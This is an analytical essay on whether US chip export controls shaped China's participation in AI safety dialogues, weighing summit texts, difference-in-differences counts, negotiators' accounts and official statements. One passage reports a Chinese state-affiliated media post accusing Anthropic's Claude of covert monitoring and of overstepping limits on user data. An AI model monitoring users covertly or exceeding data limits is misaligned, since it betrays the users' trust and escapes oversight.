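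The AI summits are more revealing, because China signed some statements and not others. For the Seoul summit in May 2024, the organisers invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. China attended but did not sign the ministerial statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when an AI system poses a "severe risk", according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Five days later, in Seoul, Premier Li Qiang joined the leaders of South Korea and Japan in a declaration that praised South Korea for hosting the AI summit.

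China signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not. Beijing also sent Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special representative. He was much more senior than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley, and AI Safety in China ranks him among the country's top 24 officials. Washington had tightened chip controls twice in the previous ten weeks. But the Paris statement was mostly about developing AI and only secondarily about safety, so it required less of China than the Seoul text did.

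In February 2023, China joined more than 60 countries in signing a "call to action" on military AI at a conference in The Hague. Reuters described it as modest and not legally binding in *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. A follow-up conference in Seoul in September 2024 produced a blueprint that called for human control and thorough risk assessments. *International Guidelines for Military AI* reports that China and about 30 other countries did not sign it.

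China signed in The Hague and Paris but did not sign either text in Seoul. The host's chip policy doesn't explain this, because the Netherlands was about to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China when it hosted the Hague conference, and South Korea had no comparable controls of its own. The content of the texts explains it better, since China signed general statements and avoided more specific ones. Its choices could reflect suspicion of texts that Washington supported, but a government that simply disliked commitments would have done the same.

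The founding membership of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization doesn't divide countries by chip policy either. Lingua Sinica reports that no major Western economy joined when it was founded in July 2026, and Singapore and Japan are also missing from the list of founders.

### The Netherlands and Japan

The Netherlands and Japan make some of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and both restricted its export in 2023. Associated Press (2024) reported that the Dutch did so after Washington urged its allies to follow its example. If Beijing punishes countries for controls by refusing to discuss AI with them, it should have refused to discuss AI with these two countries as well.

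China kept up high-level contact with the Netherlands through 2023 and into 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's country profile, *China and Kingdom of the Netherlands*, lists five contacts in 2023 between leaders, foreign ministers or a Chinese vice president, and four in the first nine months of 2024. One of the 2023 contacts was only an exchange of greetings at a summit. The two governments also signed a memorandum on science and technology in September 2023.

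China also kept raising AI. On 26 February 2024, a vice foreign minister proposed that the two countries "tap the potential of cooperation in artificial intelligence", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). When Xi met the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, a month later, he protested about "technological barriers" but also offered to expand cooperation on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *Xi Jinping fumes over US-Europe moves to limit technology access* (2024). The controls may even have encouraged the offer, since the Dutch government had something Xi wanted and could decide how strictly to withhold it.

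The following year looks less friendly. In January 2025 the Netherlands, under American pressure, announced that it would widen its controls on chip technology from 1 April, according to Reuters. On 22 May its foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, reached six understandings with Wang Yi in Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the Netherlands Reach Six Common Understandings During Foreign Ministers' Talks* (2025) mentions semiconductors, climate change and equal rights for women, but not AI. China had held its AI dialogue with Britain in Beijing two days earlier.

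The Dutch may not have asked for AI talks, so the absence of such talks doesn't necessarily show that Beijing penalised them while rewarding the British. Britain had made AI safety a speciality since the Bletchley summit, and the Netherlands had not. In March 2026, a later Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, also named climate change and water management as areas for cooperation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

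Japan's case is even less clear. In the declaration that Li signed in Seoul on 27 May 2024, China, Japan and South Korea recognised "the importance of mutual communication on AI" and promised to try to restart meetings of their science and technology ministers. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Declaration of the Ninth ROK-Japan-China Trilateral Summit* (2024), also has a line about continuing to communicate on export controls. In March 2025 China and Japan agreed on 20 points at an economic dialogue. The examples in CGTN's *China, Japan reach 20 consensus points in high-level economic dialogue* (2025) include care for the elderly, food safety and supply chains, but not AI.

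That dialogue was the first of its kind in six years, a gap that Japan Today attributes mainly to the pandemic. The two countries were also quarrelling over territory and over Japan's release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, according to ABC News' *China and Japan agree to talks on security issues*. Japan began to release the water in August 2023, a month after its chipmaking controls took effect. Any worsening of relations that summer could have come from the controls or the water release, and the Chinese public was far angrier about the water.

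### A difference-in-differences estimate

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected one. Here the Netherlands and Japan are the affected group, and Britain, France, Singapore and the EU are the comparison. The before and after periods are divided at July 2023, when Japan's rules took effect (the Dutch rules followed in September). The table shows the average number of official two-way dialogues and joint declarations on AI per partner. It leaves out the three-country declaration from Seoul because AI is only a small part of it.

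| Group | July 2021–June 2023 | July 2023–June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UK, France, Singapore and EU | 0 | 1 | +1 |

If *T* is the average for the affected group and *C* the average for the comparison group, the estimate is

(*T* after − *T* before) − (*C* after − *C* before) = (0 − 0) − (1 − 0) = −1

Taken literally, joining the controls cost a country one AI dialogue or declaration over two years.

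Of the six partners, the two that joined the controls are the only two without any AI dialogue or declaration. If joining made no difference, the chance of this pattern would be one in 15, or about 7%, because there are 15 ways to choose two partners out of six. This is suggestive but doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold. No result could reach it with only two partners that joined and four that didn't.

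The estimate is unreliable because the comparison countries are badly chosen. Britain, France, Singapore and the EU are in the table because they are known for having discussed AI with China. A fairer comparison for the Netherlands would include countries such as Belgium, Denmark, Sweden and Austria. If all four had no AI dialogue with China in either period, the comparison group's average would be 0.5, which would halve the estimate. The chance that two countries picked at random from the ten would both have no dialogue would rise to one in three. Including the EU is also a problem, because the Netherlands is a member and the EU holds talks partly on its behalf.

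The method also assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if neither had adopted controls. Researchers usually check this by looking at whether the groups moved together beforehand. Here that check is uninformative, because governments had hardly begun to hold AI talks before the controls and both groups were at zero.

This method can go badly wrong, as putting the United States in the affected group shows. China and the United States held one AI dialogue and agreed one joint statement on AI between July 2023 and June 2025, and none in the two years before. The estimate for the United States is therefore (2 − 0) − (1 − 0) = +1. This implies that American controls led to one more dialogue with the United States, although the same method found that controls led to one fewer with the Netherlands and Japan. The real reason is surely that AI talks between the two leading AI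 powers were going to grow faster than talks between China and Singapore, whatever happened to chips.

The comparison also depends on what counts as engagement. China offered to cooperate with the Netherlands on AI twice in early 2024 alone. If we counted those offers, we would also have to count every similar offer to the other five partners, and China makes such offers freely.

#### When China seeks out other partners

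Finally, the controls must not affect the comparison group. They may well do so, because a government that can't make progress with one country tries others. AI Safety in China suggested in 2025 that China's dialogue with Britain could become an important channel to the West because the American one seemed to have stalled. If China talks to Britain because it can't or won't talk to the United States, then Britain can't serve as an unaffected comparison.

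Suppose that without American controls China would hold two AI dialogues with Washington and one with London. Because of the controls, it drops one with Washington and adds one with London. The true effect on talks with Washington is −1. But Washington has lost one and London has gained one, so the comparison gives

(−1) − (+1) = −2

This is twice the true effect. The comparison can also understate the effect. If the controls made Beijing wary of every Western government, so that London also lost a dialogue, the comparison would give (−1) − (−1) = 0 even though the controls had done damage.

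Singer and colleagues describe China's AI safety network, which could reflect such a search for partners. It showed that Beijing was willing to discuss the most advanced AI outside the UN, its traditionally preferred venue. But the network's founders wanted a counterpart to the American institute as well as the British one, so they were looking for a way into those discussions more than for a substitute for the United States.

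A better study would use countries whose relations with China barely depend on US chip policy, and would choose them before looking at their AI talks. It would also help if more countries joined or left the controls at different times, because the effect of the controls would then be easier to separate from that of other events in the same summer.

### Indices of US-China relations

Another approach is to look only at the United States and use statistics to allow for the general state of its relations with China, which two monthly measures could track. Tsinghua University's Institute of International Relations scores China's relations with the United States and other major powers from −9 (most hostile) to 9 (friendliest) by rating events such as summits and sanctions. The economists John Rogers, Bo Sun and Tony Sun have built an index of US-China tension based on how often American newspaper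 articles about the two countries also contain words for conflict.

With either measure, a researcher could estimate

talks(*t*) = *α* + *β* × rule(*t*) + *γ* × relations(*t* − 1) + error

where *t* is the month, rule(*t*) is 1 if Washington has recently tightened controls and 0 if not, and *β* is the effect we are looking for. The score for relations comes from the month before the rule, because a later score would hide any harm the rule did by souring relations.

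No published study seems to have tried this for AI talks, and the result would be hard to trust. An index built from events or newspaper stories partly measures chip rules and summits themselves. A new rule worsens the score and an AI dialogue improves it, so using the score to explain AI talks is partly circular. Monthly data are also too coarse to show the order of events. In November 2026, Washington issued the remote-access rule on the 16th and Trump met Xi on the 19th, so both would fall in the same monthly observation.

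The bigger problem is that there are too few events. The two governments held official AI talks, or their presidents discussed AI at a meeting that led to a statement or plan, in only six of the 50 months from October 2022 to November 2026. A common, though disputed, rule of thumb is that this kind of analysis needs about ten events for each factor. Separating the effects of four factors (chip rules, US-China relations, new AI models and the change of US president) would therefore take about 40 events. At the present rate, the remaining 34 would take about another 24 years.

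Shared trends are also a problem. The number of American chip rules, the ability of AI models and the number of AI meetings have all grown since 2022, and any two things that grow over the same four years will be correlated. Statisticians normally remove a shared trend by looking at month-to-month changes, but there have been so few meetings that most of those changes are zero.

### Survey experiments

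An experiment would deal with confounders properly. Researchers could randomly assign Chinese citizens to read a news story about either a new American chip rule or something else, then ask them all whether China should discuss AI safety with the United States. Because the assignment is random, any clear difference between the two groups' answers would come from the story.

The survey would need a manageable number of people. If half of the second group supported talks, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points. They could also vary the reason given for the rule. If support for talks fell only a little when the rule was justified by weapons development, but a lot when the same rule was justified by keeping America ahead, that would back up Triolo's complaint about how Americans explain the controls.

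There also doesn't appear to be a published survey experiment on support for AI talks. Even a good one would miss part of the effect, because nearly everyone in China who follows the news has known about the controls for years. The story would only remind respondents of the controls, and the group that didn't read it wouldn't show what people would think if the controls didn't exist. Respondents may also give the answer they think is safe. Most importantly, the Chinese public doesn't decide whether China joins AI talks. Researchers would need to survey the officials who do, and those officials are unlikely to respond.

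### What studies of science have found

Researchers have had more success with scientific collaboration, because there are many scientists to study. In a 2024 working paper, *Building a Wall Around Science*, Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and two colleagues applied a difference-in-differences design to CVs and publications. They found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American PhD programme. Chinese researchers also began to cite American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work as often as before. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2–6%.

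Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and two colleagues studied a narrower shock in an article published the same year. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties. The researchers followed more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with people in China with those who had worked with people in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the researchers took citations into account.

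These designs work because their comparison groups are large and fairly similar. They provide good evidence that political tension can reduce contact between the two countries even among people who want to cooperate, which makes the slow damage that Triolo and Xiao worry about more believable. But they measure the effects of investigations, suspicion and the general worsening of relations, mostly before October 2022, and not the effects of any chip rule.

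Only simple counts are available for research on AI safety itself. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it has stayed ahead since. They leave out the incomplete figures for 2023 and 2024, so their chart ends at about the time the broad chip controls began. They also find far more cooperation between academics than between the two governments. Researchers can count thousands of decisions by individual scientists, such as quietly dropping a co-author because of worries about a visa, but the Chinese government has made only a handful of decisions about AI talks with Washington.

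## What Chinese statements and negotiators' accounts show

There are few official decisions to count, but statements by the people involved can also help explain why China made them. Chinese officials have protested American chip controls for years, often while discussing AI risk, and several Americans who dealt with them have described the talks.

This evidence is easy to misuse because most of the statements don't give a reason for anything China did. A complaint ("we oppose these controls") shows only that Beijing dislikes the controls, and governments complain about many things while continuing to meet. Statements bear directly on cause when they link the controls to engagement, either in advance as a condition ("no AI talks unless you lift them") or afterwards as an explanation ("we cancelled the meeting because of the chip rule"). Even then, a condition may be a bluff and an explanation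 may be a pretext.

Beijing sometimes says publicly why it breaks off talks. In July 2024, for example, it suspended arms-control talks and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. But no Chinese official appears to have publicly refused or cancelled AI talks and given chip controls as the reason.

### Two readouts from Geneva

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published a short summary the next day. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the two governments exchanged views on AI safety and the United States raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Watson didn't elaborate on the misuse, as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Her statement doesn't mention chip controls.

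The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, mostly concerns AI governance. China wanted the United Nations to take the lead and was willing to communicate more with other countries, including the United States. The summary then states a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) translates the same words as a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression". Neither version names a particular American measure. RSIS thinks the sentence "clearly refers" to export controls. That is probably right, but it could also refer to the limits on American investment in Chinese AI that Biden had ordered the previous August.

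Each government published its own grievance and left out the other's. The Chinese complaint is no more proof that US restrictions made Beijing unwilling to talk than Watson's complaint about misuse is proof that Chinese misuse of AI made Washington unwilling.

American participants remember chips as a much larger part of the meeting. McGuire writes that the United States sent leading technical experts to outline the greatest shared risks, while China "sent diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips". Four people who attended also said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that the Chinese delegation quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper doesn't identify the four, so McGuire's account may not be independent of theirs.

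Calling the Chinese delegation "diplomats" is a simplification. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led it, but both readouts also list the four technical and economic agencies that supported his department. McGuire may still be right about the individuals, since an agency's name doesn't show whether the person it sent could discuss how to test a model. The American list, which consists of the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, doesn't show this either.

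Accounts also differ on why politics and trade came up. MacCarthy and Schonander think the conversation drifted there because of who attended. (They also describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, which neither readout mentions.) McGuire thinks Beijing saw the talks from the start as a way to get American technology. Singer says the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI". Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, fits Singer's account. It reports that when Chinese participants in those exchanges discuss AI safety, they include American chip restrictions among the practical problems, along with content rules and copyright. If the Chinese officials in Geneva thought the same way, they may not have seen chips as a change of subject.

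According to all of these accounts, the controls affected what China talked about. This is reasonable evidence that they made the Geneva meeting less useful for discussing AI risk, but hardly any evidence that they made China less willing to attend.

Jake Sullivan's account is milder than McGuire's. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the session produced no significant results but that both sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. If so, the Chinese delegation can't have spent the whole meeting on chips.

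### Why there was no second round

Sullivan met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, on 27 and 28 August 2024, fifteen weeks after the Geneva talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reports that they agreed to hold a second round of government AI talks "at an appropriate time". It also reports that Wang urged the United States to end its suppression of China in science and technology.

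Sullivan offered him no concessions on the controls. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) records Sullivan as saying that the United States would go on taking "necessary actions" to stop others using its advanced technologies against it. China therefore accepted a second round in principle while protesting about the controls and hearing that they would continue. The American readout is vaguer about the talks, mentioning only "next steps" on AI safety, though Sullivan told reporters the next day that the two governments were working towards another round.

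The phrase "at an appropriate time" is noncommittal, whereas the White House said that a call between military commanders would take place "in the near future". Beijing could have used the vaguer wording to wait for a concession on chips, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and no official on either side appears to have said publicly that the controls prevented the second round.

Officials and analysts have offered other reasons why the dialogue stalled. The Trump administration initially showed little interest, despite Sullivan's advice to continue the dialogue. That explains why nothing happened after January 2025, but the inactivity in the autumn of 2024 needs another explanation. Geopolitechs, citing people familiar with the discussions, reports that in that period many Americans were dissatisfied with the Geneva talks and complained privately about the Chinese delegation. Washington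 then organised a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. Asia Society argues that the dialogue didn't survive the change of president mainly because it relied on diplomats and White House staff rather than institutions that could test advanced models.

The nuclear statement may also have taken up much of the negotiators' effort. Sullivan writes that it took more than a year to negotiate. He attributes some of the difficulty to Russia's opposition to similar language elsewhere, which meant that China would have to distance itself from Moscow to agree. This is a reason for China's slowness on AI that is unrelated to chips.

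A new chip rule probably did not cause the delay that autumn. Washington's next major tightening came only on 2 December, near the end of Biden's term. Beijing may have expected it, and the existing controls may have made officials less eager to set a date. But those controls were already at least ten months old when Wang agreed to a second round.

### The conditions of August 2026

The clearest Chinese conditions came two years later, from an account that isn't formally part of the government. On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Officials were then preparing for AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking, and reports two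 demands:

- Before any "substantive" discussions, the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.
- The talks must distinguish genuine security threats from "mere technological competition", and all participants must draw that line jointly.

As Bloomberg reports them, neither demand mentions chips. The second could cover chip controls indirectly, because Beijing would certainly count them as competition. The post also described the American approach to AI as part of a broader effort to contain China, but it mainly criticized Anthropic, whose model Claude it accused of covert monitoring and of overstepping limits on user data.

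Imran Khalid calls the conditions "procedural" in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) argues similarly, about China's position in general, that Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards. On this reading, the dispute was about who defines AI safety, and better access to Nvidia chips would not have settled it.

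The two governments held their AI dialogue in New York 21 days after the post. The United States can hardly have met the first demand by then, since its new system for reviewing advanced models was still voluntary. The demand may have been a bargaining position, or Beijing may not have regarded the New York talks as "substantive", a word it can define however it likes. Using a media account also let Beijing make a demand that it could drop without embarrassment.

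The New York talks are better evidence than the post. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and describes those controls as what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, still called the talks "not bad", and both sides agreed to meet again on AI. If Beijing had made discussing chips a condition of attending, we would expect it to have stayed away.

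Greer had a reason to emphasise the exclusion, because many in Congress would have attacked any hint of a deal on chips. Xi was also due at the White House four days later, so a Chinese boycott would have been damaging for Beijing. The episode is strong evidence against the idea that Beijing won't attend AI talks without progress on chips. It is much weaker evidence of what Beijing would demand in return for a major concession, such as outside testing of its models.

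### The protests of 17 November 2026

Two Chinese ministries protested the day after Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", or applying its own law abroad. He said the restrictions went against the two governments' common understandings and promised "necessary steps" without specifying them.

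The commerce ministry was a little more specific about when it would act, saying China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It also said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and that it hoped Washington would return to consultation.

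Both protests included threats, but neither, as reported, mentioned AI talks. The commerce ministry set a condition for taking countermeasures but didn't say what they would be.

The ministry's silence on AI talks in its November protest is informative because it had called for AI dialogue when it protested other American measures in July and October, so it evidently considers the subject part of its business. If Beijing had wanted to warn that chip rules put the dialogue at risk, the November protest was an obvious place to do it.

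But Xi was about to host Trump, and threatening AI talks that week would have threatened his own summit. Trivium China (2026) had written in May that Chinese officials would tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington didn't "dramatically escalate them overnight". Beijing may not have considered the remote-access rule a dramatic escalation, or may have been saving its response for later.

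### How far a statement should move the odds

A likelihood ratio can show how little a complaint proves. The rule for using one is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance, or odds of one to one, to the claim that chip controls were the main reason there was no second round after Geneva. (All percentages here are illustrative.) If the claim is true, the chance that Beijing would complain publicly about American technology restrictions that year is 90%. If it is false, the chance is still 85%, because Beijing complains about them anyway. The likelihood ratio is 90/85, or about 1.06, so a complaint raises the probability of the claim from 50% to about 51%.

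Suppose a reliable record shows that a Chinese official privately declined a date for the second round and named chip controls as the reason. The chance of such a message might be 40% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false, to allow for the possibility that Beijing could use chips as a pretext. The likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 95%.

Once Beijing has settled on a standard protest, it will repeat it whether or not the controls stopped the talks, so later complaints have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. Counting ten complaints as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 1.06, would wrongly raise the probability from 50% to 64%.

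The lack of a known private refusal is also weak evidence. It would lower the probability from 50% to 38% if outsiders were certain to learn of a refusal, but only to 48% if they had a one-in-five chance of learning of it.

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to reconstruct the causes of a single event. They sort evidence into four standard tests, which differ in how much finding the evidence supports a claim and how much failing to find it weakens the claim. The table applies these tests to the same claim about the missing second round and assumes that researchers can access the relevant records.

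| Test | Example | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Public complaint about restrictions | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | Chip controls appear in China's internal papers on whether to hold the round | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | Private refusal that names chips | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
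| Doubly decisive | Full minutes of the decision, with chips as the main reason | 90% | 2% | 45 | 0.10 |

Hoop evidence is evidence that should exist if a claim is true, so its absence nearly rules the claim out, while its presence supports the claim only modestly. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports a claim, but many true claims never produce any. Finding or not finding doubly decisive evidence would nearly settle whether a claim is true.

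Nearly everything Chinese officials have said in public about chips is weak evidence that can neither confirm nor rule out an explanation. The New York talks are stronger evidence, because Beijing attended without chips on the agenda, which contradicts the claim that it won't attend AI talks unless they are. The August 2024 agreement to hold a second round is weaker evidence against the claim that the controls had made China unwilling to continue, because Beijing could agree in principle without intending to set a date.

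### Who is speaking

Public protests are partly a performance, so it would help to know whether Chinese officials say something different in private. Asked about technology restrictions in August 2024, Sullivan said only that the Chinese position "was consistent in the room" with what officials had said publicly (American Presidency Project, *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's News Conference in Beijing, China*, 2024). This suggests that the complaints are sincere. It also means that private complaints add little to the public ones.

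A commentator in Townhall (2026) heard much the same from Chinese party advisers, AI lab directors and security strategists. They all complained first about export controls, then about blacklists and limits on remote computing, before asking to move the conversation from competition to "managed risk". The commentator concludes that Trump's approach is working. The account suggests that people can complain about chip controls and want to discuss AI risk in the same meeting. It doesn't show that the pressure led to the request, which also came a month after Mythos.

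The two ministries also have different jobs. The commerce ministry defends Chinese companies against trade restrictions, so its protests are predictable. The foreign ministry led the Geneva delegation, and a refusal from its negotiators would be more informative. In the summer of 2026, Tsinghua CISS, the university centre where Xiao Qian works, noted that the foreign ministry was talking about preventing the misuse of AI while the commerce ministry was accusing Washington of double standards and hegemony. The centre warned that a cycle of retaliation could undermine the dialogue, but the measures it described just before that warning concerned Chinese robots, power equipment and AI models, and Alibaba's ban on Claude, not chip controls.

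Almost all the detailed testimony about Geneva comes from Americans with a stake in the controls. McGuire worked on the controls and wants them tightened. Tarun Chhabra co-led the American delegation. By December 2025 he was Anthropic's head of national security, and he submitted *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) to the Senate in that role. Sullivan oversaw both the controls and the talks. An account in which China wasted the meeting by complaining about chips suits people who support both the controls and the talks, because it lets them blame Beijing for the result. If one of them said the controls had ruined the dialogue, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would reflect badly on their own work.

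Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials regard any American initiative that would limit a capability as "a trap". His account comes closest to explaining Chinese reluctance, but he doesn't blame the chip controls in particular. If officials would have been this suspicious without the controls, the controls can't be the whole cause, though they may have deepened the suspicion.

Chinese analysts draw a more direct link between the controls and China's willingness to engage. According to Geopolitechs, many argue that tighter US limits on computing power make it hard to trust that US safety proposals aren't meant to hold China back. This causal claim supports the argument from suspicion. But these analysts aren't the officials who decide, and the same article reports several other obstacles. Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let Americans gather intelligence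 on Chinese companies. Others worry that a deal between the two powers would hurt China's standing with developing countries, or doubt that an American promise would outlast the next election.

### Coding a full set of statements

A researcher would do better to collect every official Chinese statement since October 2022 that mentions either American technology restrictions or AI talks, rather than pick out striking quotations. The collection should include statements about AI talks that don't mention chips, because if it held only statements that mention both, Beijing would seem to connect the two every time it spoke.

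For each statement, the researcher would record the date, the speaker, the audience, and whether a reporter's question prompted it. They would then classify it as a complaint, a condition or an explanation, and note what it threatened to withhold and whether Beijing carried out the threat. A line that the foreign ministry, Xinhua and Global Times all repeat on the same day should count once. The main statements discussed here would look like this:

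| Date | Speaker | Kind of statement | What it says about talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2024 | Foreign ministry | Complaint about restrictions in AI | Willing to communicate more |
| 17 July 2024 | Foreign ministry | Explanation that names Taiwan arms sales | Suspends arms-control talks |
| 28 Aug. 2024 | Foreign ministry | Complaint about technology suppression | Agrees to a second AI round |
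| 30 Aug. 2026 | Yuyuan Tantian | Conditions on rules and definitions | No "substantive" AI talks until the US meets them |
| 17 Nov. 2026 | Foreign ministry | Complaint about the chip rule, with a vague threat | AI talks not mentioned |
| 17 Nov. 2026 | Commerce ministry | Complaint about the chip rule, with a threat of countermeasures | AI talks not mentioned |

Two people who read Chinese should classify the statements separately, without knowing whether talks followed. They should also correct for agreement by chance. Suppose they agree on 90% of the statements, and each classifies 85% as complaints, 10% as conditions and 5% as explanations. They would agree on about 74% just by assigning the labels at random in those proportions. A common measure called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the remaining agreement that they actually achieved:

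(0.90 − 0.735) / (1 − 0.735) ≈ 0.62

That is respectable but much less impressive than 90%. The disagreements would probably concern borderline conditions, which matter most here.

### Records that would decide it

The most useful records would be the messages sent between August 2024 and January 2025 about dates for a second round of talks, because they would show whether anyone proposed a date, who declined it, and why they said they did. The US government should have copies of some of these messages. Biden's White House records open to public requests in January 2030, five years after he left office, though classified ones may take much longer.

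China's instructions to its Geneva delegation would be even better evidence, particularly if officials wrote them before the meeting. Instructions to seek relief from chip controls and avoid technical commitments would support McGuire's account. Instructions to discuss risk and register a protest would instead support the published readout.

Interviews could fill some of the gap sooner. The best people to ask are the officials who arranged the meetings, because they know why dates slipped and have less need to defend a policy. Before mentioning chips, an interviewer should ask why the second round didn't happen, and should question Americans and Chinese separately. If Yang Tao's colleagues and the American organisers independently named chip controls, that would be very strong evidence.

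At their September 2026 summit, the two governments scheduled another round of AI talks for November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Washington issued the remote-access rule in mid-November. Messages from the days before and after 16 November would offer another chance to see whether Beijing changed the date, agenda or delegates, and whether it gave the rule as the reason.
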